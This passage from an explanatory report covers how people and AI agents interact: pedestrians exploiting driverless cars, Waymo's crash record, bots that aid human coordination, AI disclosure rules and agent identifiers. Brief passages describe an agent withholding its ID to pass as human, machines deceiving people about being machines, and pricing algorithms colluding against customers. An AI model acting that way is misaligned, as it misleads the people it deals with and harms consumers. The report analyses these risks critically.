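
(1 − p) · 1 − p · 10,000.

This comes to about −9 with a human driver who fails to stop one time in 1,000, so the pedestrian waits. It comes to about 0.9 with a car that fails one time in 100,000, so the pedestrian steps out. Records of pedestrians encountering human drivers would mostly show the pedestrians waiting, and a car trained on those records would predict that pedestrians will wait for it too.

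The argument requires that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that while driverless cars are spreading gradually, people may be unsure whether a car is driverless and wait. They are less likely to be unsure if the cars are easy to recognise, and Waymo's have a conspicuous sensor dome.

Making the car more assertive solves this problem less easily with pedestrians than with other drivers. A driver who cuts in risks damaging their own car, so they may back down if a Waymo starts to move. A pedestrian who has already stepped out knows that the car has to stop, even if it seemed about to keep going.

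*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary for city planners, added that driverless cars might exploit each other in the same way, by cutting in because the other car is sure to brake. Millard-Ball also imagined a stadium emptying after the Super Bowl. Each spectator tells their car to arrive at the right moment, so each car circles the block or creeps along the kerb, and 70,000 cars doing this would bring the area to a standstill. Better driving among machines would not prevent the jam, because every car is doing what its owner wants. Millard-Ball also saw a benefit in pedestrians' new power, which could make city centres better places to walk.

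Reports on the cars include examples of people taking advantage of them, but do not measure how often this happens. The Austin driver who goes first at stop signs is one example, and the pedestrian in North Beach is another, if Cruise's account is right. Electrek mentions San Franciscans who covered the cars' sensors with traffic cones to stop them. Austin Monitor describes a Cruise car that blocked a road for 20 minutes in September 2023 after what the company said was an attack by a pedestrian. Firefighters wanted to move the car, but a remote Cruise employee refused, unable to verify who they were. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) describes police records in which suspects used Waymos as getaway cars.

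Not all of this is exploitation in Millard-Ball's sense. Putting a cone on a car is a protest or a prank, and the person saves no time by doing it. Some of the behaviour may not be specific to machines. An Austin resident told Fox 7 Austin that students near the university ignored stop signs when they were late for class, and they may well do that in front of human drivers too. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same crossing.

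### Waymo's crash record

Incidents like these have to be weighed against the distance driven. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 841 more crashes that injured someone. By that estimate, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 82 per cent lower, at 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. It also had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about 3 instead of 58.

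The reduction varies by crash type. The table shows most types of injury crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
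| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The figures for pedestrians support Millard-Ball's premise that people can rely on the cars to stop, but do not show whether they step out more often as a result. If they do, the cars have avoided even more collisions than the table suggests.

Front-to-rear collisions show the smallest improvement. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. This may be because Waymos brake when the driver behind does not expect it, so their unusual behaviour causes people to hit them.

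A rough calculation gives only limited support to that suspicion. Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, so a collision between two cars adds one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle to the count. About half of the 169 vehicles, or 85, would therefore have been struck from behind. Waymo does not publish how its 88 cases divide. Even if the Waymo was struck from behind in all of them, drivers hit Waymos about as often as they hit each other. The 48 per cent reduction would then have come from Waymos almost never hitting the vehicle in front.

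This result depends on a correction for crashes that people never report to the police, which Waymo puts at 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without the correction, the expected number of struck vehicles falls to about 57, and 88 would be well above it. Waymo makes no correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, because nobody has estimated how many of them go unreported. Waymo had 34 front-to-rear cases in this category. Half of the expected 57 is 28 or 29, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If people leave some of these crashes unreported too, the true difference is smaller. The data are thus consistent with a modest increase in people running into Waymos, but not with a large increase in serious crashes of this kind.

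The overall comparison also leaves out motorways and cannot adjust for the time of day, and its human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. On the age of the cars, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of these limits seems large enough to account for all of the 82 per cent reduction.

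For the 2024 proposal, the record is good evidence that a machine can deal safely with people, who still drive most of the vehicles around it. But the record cannot show which kind of training produced this result, because Waymo combines human driving, driverless driving and simulation. The record also counts crashes but not delays, so a car that waited indefinitely at a junction would score very well on every measure in the table unless someone ran into it.

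### Limits of the public record

Almost everything known about driverless cars obstructing each other comes from bystanders' videos. People film two cars stuck at a junction but not the thousands that pass without trouble, and a standoff on a quiet street at night may go unrecorded. Waymo was providing over 500,000 trips a week when the Atlanta videos appeared, so a handful of clips is weak evidence of how common such encounters are.

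No company or regulator publishes a rate of failures between driverless cars, though the companies could calculate one from their own logs. Waymo's crash types do not separate collisions between two of its own cars from the rest. The California Public Utilities Commission (2024) did not require companies to report stuck cars until November 2024, more than a year after the Austin jam. The state's newer rules also require data on immobilised vehicles, system failures and hard braking, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The data on hard braking could help explain the rear-end collisions. In Arizona, a bill to make companies report near misses failed, according to SFist.

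Even where companies have to report, as in California, they may black out individual entries or whole tables while regulators review their confidentiality claims, according to *Reported vehicle IDs*, Platform Aeronaut's unofficial guide to the state's filings. A count of stuck cars is of little use for this question unless it records what each car was waiting for.

Calculating a rate would also require the number of times driverless cars meet each other, which is still small in most places. If a share s of the cars in a district are driverless and cars meet at random, s² of all encounters between two cars are between driverless ones. When s is 1 per cent, one encounter in 10,000 is between two driverless cars, while about one in 50 is between a driverless car and a human driver. If s rises to 10 per cent, encounters between driverless cars become a hundred times as common, at one in 100.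 Standoffs may therefore have been rare so far because driverless cars seldom meet. The exceptions are depots and waiting areas, where companies bring the cars together and where two of the clearest problems arose.

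## Design measures other than training

Some of the failures described so far can be fixed without new training data. Waymo quietened its depot by updating its cars' software, and a fixed priority rule clears a junction where two cautious cars would otherwise wait forever. Such measures suit failures caused by how several parties interact, if someone can set a rule for all of them. A machine still has to learn from data what offer a person will accept.

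### Bots that make occasional random moves

A little randomness can help a group get unstuck. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions of a colouring game. In each session, the player at each of 20 positions in a network chose one of three colours. The group had five minutes to reach a colouring in which no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their own and their neighbours' colours, and their pay depended on how quickly the group finished.

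The game is hard because sensible individual choices can block a solution. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Whatever colour Ann picks, she will clash with one neighbour, so she has no reason to change, and neither does Ben. If Ann's purple neighbour switched to orange, Ann could take purple and end the clash, but that neighbour has no clash to resolve and so does not switch.

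In most sessions, the researchers replaced three people with bots without telling the players. A bot reconsidered its colour every 1.5 seconds and normally chose the one that clashed least with its neighbours. Depending on the session, it picked at random 0, 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions or random ones.

Groups made up only of people solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups whose best-connected positions were held by bots that made 10 per cent of their choices at random solved 17 of 20, with a median time of 103.1 seconds, 55.6 per cent lower (p = 0.015). Each bot made a random choice only about once every 15 seconds.

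None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position made a significant difference. One success in nine comparisons could be luck, but an overall test found differences between the conditions (p = 0.024). In another experiment, 340 people who knew about the bots took about as long to solve the game as those who did not.

Well-connected bots without randomness reduced the number of clashes but prolonged those that no single player could resolve. They unsettled the whole network with 30 per cent randomness, but with 10 per cent they reduced lasting clashes even between people who had no link to a bot.

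A bot that copied people would not have had this effect. A perfect copy of the person it replaced would have left the group failing about one game in three. A copy that always made the most common human choice would probably have behaved much like the bots without randomness. Groups of people succeeded more often when their best-connected players made a moderate number of apparently bad moves, but a copy of the average player would not learn to make more of these moves in the positions where they help. Training on people's ratings would not have produced the helpful bot either, because players were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots behaved more randomly.

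*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (2021) extends the finding to groups of machines. Randomness suits problems in which a bad move does little harm, such as network colouring, where a wrong colour lasts a few seconds. It is less suited to traffic, where a random move at a junction can cause a collision.

Bots can also influence who deals with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis had 1,024 people play a public goods game in 64 networks. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent over the game. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an openly identified bot that raised cooperation by suggesting that people form links with cooperators and cut links with non-cooperators. Hidden bots that only cooperated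 had not raised it. A machine may therefore promote cooperation between people even if people cooperate less with the machine.

### Messages that match intentions

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, gave a program a way to announce its plans. They first compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player games, and S++, which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used, did best overall. Copies of S++ learned to cooperate with each other, but when S++ played with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either.

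The researchers then let players choose from a fixed list of messages before each round, and extended the program to send and respond to them. The new version, S#, has a set of ready-made strategies. It considers strategy j only if ρⱼ ≥ α, where ρⱼ is the highest payoff it thinks the strategy could earn and α is its aspiration level. Among these, it prefers strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. It follows the one it selects for m rounds and then updates its aspiration:

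new α = λᵐ · α + (1 − λᵐ) · R.

R is the average payoff in those rounds, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the aspiration changes. The selected strategy also generates the messages, so S# usually does what it has announced.

In the final study, 66 people played three games without being told whether their partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people were paired with each other or with S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either of these pairings. Even without messages, the copies cooperated as often as people who could use messages.

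People often broke their promises or defected after cooperation was established, while S# rarely did either. Defecting nearly always lost people points. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if the people had been as honest and loyal as S#.

The study weakens the case for separate training, because one program worked with both people and copies of itself by adapting during the game and using messages that both understood. However, it does not show that messages overcome the machine penalty, because partners' identities were hidden.

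Messages also have to reach the right players. *Does communication help people coordinate?* describes groups of 20 people in a network who all had to agree on one choice. Sending messages only to neighbours did not make agreement more likely, but sending them to everyone did. Better communication is not always desirable, because competing sellers' algorithms could use it to fix prices at their customers' expense.

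### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

S# did not need information about whether its partner was a person. But when people and machines call for different responses, an agent can adapt to its partner only if it can reliably distinguish between them.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Some law enforcement systems are exempt. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that a law adopted shortly before Article 50 took effect postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, but left this duty in place.

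The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the transparency duty to agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider cannot know in advance whether it will meet people, the agent should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, and its page on the guidelines, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted.

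Naming the person an agent acts for may soften people's reactions, since people rejected fewer low offers when a machine was bargaining on someone's behalf. But the duty does not cover machine-to-machine exchanges that are not meant to reach a person, and it does not help a machine recognise people.

Disclosure can also make a machine less effective. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues discuss whether people might accept being deceived in return for better results. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury cannot see who is playing. The comparison is limited because the screen makes hiring fairer, and people have no duty to be fair to a machine.

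Consent is also difficult to obtain, because a machine cannot ask a person for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. People would instead have to agree in advance on when machines may deceive them.

The case for honesty is stronger than the 10-point drop in cooperation suggests. That figure comes from a game without conversation, and in later experiments people cooperated readily with an AI they could talk to. Cooperating also isn't always in a person's interest. Someone who knows that a friendly negotiator is a company's software can be more careful about what they reveal. The Commission says that disclosure should help people decide how far to trust an AI system. If machines often pass as people, people may also become suspicious of each other, which would be one of the third-order differences that Tsvetkova and colleagues describe.

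### How agents can recognise each other

Wikipedia already has a working scheme for identifying bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that the site's bots are documented, approved, registered and tagged. Reddit has similar norms but no effective way to keep hidden bots out. On the open internet, no single organisation can approve every agent.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information that others can consult before dealing with that instance. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) calls this information an "agent card" and notes that other agents may need to see the identifier too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one provider's domain, from global ones that work across the internet. It suggests reusing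 parts of OAuth, a standard that lets people give one online service limited access to their account on another.

An agent deciding how to behave may not need to know exactly which agent it has met. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents from the same release share a model hash, a code computed from the model's weights. The hash cannot identify the agent responsible for an action, but it could show an agent that its partner is a copy and probably follows the same conventions.

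A hostile agent could use the same code to learn which weaknesses to try, so the scheme lets agents reveal only some of their attributes, depending on the situation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. It predicts that services that deal only with agents will find it easiest to require an ID.

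An ID can prove that a partner is a particular agent, but a missing ID does not prove that the partner is a person. An agent can leave out its ID if it expects better treatment as a human, as it would from the DeepSeek model described earlier. To prevent this, people would have to prove that they are human, which would mean giving up some privacy.

### Driverless cars from different companies

Driverless cars can usually see each other, so a priority rule can work without communication. If the car on the right goes first, two cars at a junction each need to know only where the other is. The rule fails when four cars arrive together, because each has another on its right. A tie-breaker would solve this. For example, if no car has moved for two seconds, the one facing closest to north could go first. In a street too narrow for two cars to pass, the car with the shorter distance to reverse could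 give way.

All companies would have to adopt the same tie-breaker, and their cars would have to assess the situation the same way. If one car detects a tie and the other detects that it arrived first, they may still get stuck or both go. Regulators could write the rules into traffic law, but the cars would still have to watch for people who break them.

Radio messages between vehicles can settle cases that no rule covers. One car can announce that it will reverse, so that the other waits. In a line of traffic, a message that the leader is braking can reach the cars at the back before the cars directly ahead of them slow down. Cars from different companies need compatible radios, a common message format and agreement on what each message commits the sender to. They also need digital signatures, because without them someone could stop traffic on a whole street by sending false messages.

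If driverless cars can exchange messages only with cars from the same company, the benefit shrinks as the number of companies grows. Let sᵢ be company i's share of the driverless cars in a city. If cars meet at random, the share of encounters between driverless cars that involve two cars from the same company is Σᵢ sᵢ². With four companies of equal size, this is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the cars could not exchange messages in three quarters of these encounters.

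Central dispatch can stop a company from sending 20 taxis down one narrow street, as Cruise did in Austin. It counts the cars on each street and diverts others once the street is full. Priority rules and messages don't prevent this kind of crowding. A company can run central dispatch for its own fleet with data it already has, but if four companies each allow five cars on a street, 20 can still arrive together.

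Preventing this requires a shared count and a rule for dividing the space. The city or another neutral body would probably run both. Companies would have to report where their cars are, which could reveal where their customers are. Dispatch also needs a reliable connection. Cruise said limited bandwidth delayed help during the North Beach jam. Cars therefore need a safe way to clear the road when they cannot reach the dispatcher.

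### Trading in batches

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed changing how financial exchanges process orders so that trading programs gain less from being fast. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for 100 dollars, and public news then raises its value to 101. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine others try to buy. If all ten are equally fast, there is a 90 per cent chance that one of the nine buys the share before the firm can cancel, gaining a dollar at the firm's expense.

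The winner was faster but no better informed, so firms spend heavily to become slightly faster. Those that post offers also charge all their customers more to cover losses to faster traders. Budish and his co-authors studied price gaps between two nearly identical investments, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Faster programs shortened the median gap from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit from a gap hardly changed.

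In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries them out together at a single price that balances supply and demand. In the example, the seller usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't, the nine buyers compete on price instead of speed and bid the share up to about 101 dollars. A program that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than the rest has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, which happens one time in 1,000.

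The proposal is supported by a theoretical model and records of ordinary trading, but not by a trial of batch auctions. It also would not remove one cause of the flash crash. Programs that all sell when prices fall could still do so in successive batches, and the tenth of a second between batches is too short for people to intervene.

### Diversity and a hierarchy of rules

Tsvetkova and colleagues advise policymakers to keep the population of machines diverse, because similar machines can all fail at once. Their clearest example is an outage of ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism from Wikipedia. Other bots, people using software tools and people editing by hand eventually removed the vandalism, though more slowly than usual. This shows the value of having a substitute, but it is only one case.

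They also cite experiments in which bots that made groups more diverse or more resilient improved forecasting and answers to general knowledge questions. But in one team prediction task, an algorithm that promoted minority opinions made individuals more accurate, while its effect on the team's accuracy faded.

Diversity among driverless cars makes it rarer for all of them to stop at once, but it can also cause conflicts between makes. Suppose that each make has a fault that stops its whole fleet on one day in 100. If a city has only one make, every car stops on that day. If it has four makes with equal shares and independent faults, a quarter of the cars stop on about four days in 100, but all of them stop together only once in 100 million days. The average number of stopped cars is the same. However, with four makes, three quarters of encounters between driverless cars are between different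 makes, whose conventions may clash. Cities therefore benefit from cars that differ in how they detect and handle problems but share rules for giving way.

Systems from different companies can still have the same faults, since the companies may buy the same maps or build their agents on the same language model. A regulator would have to look at what the systems have in common as well as count the companies.

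The proposed hierarchy of rules has less evidence behind it. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest adapting the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws to interaction between machines, but report no trial of such a hierarchy. Under Asimov's laws, a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. A driverless car might put people's safety first, then the customs of human drivers, and then conventions agreed between machines. If a cyclist were passing between two such cars, both would wait, even if their convention for breaking ties required one to go.

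Such a ranking would settle conflicts between rules, but it could make standoffs worse. A car that stays still hits nobody, so it appears to satisfy the first rule even while it blocks an ambulance. Designers would have to count obstruction as a possible harm to people and decide how long a car may wait before it has to back up or call for help.
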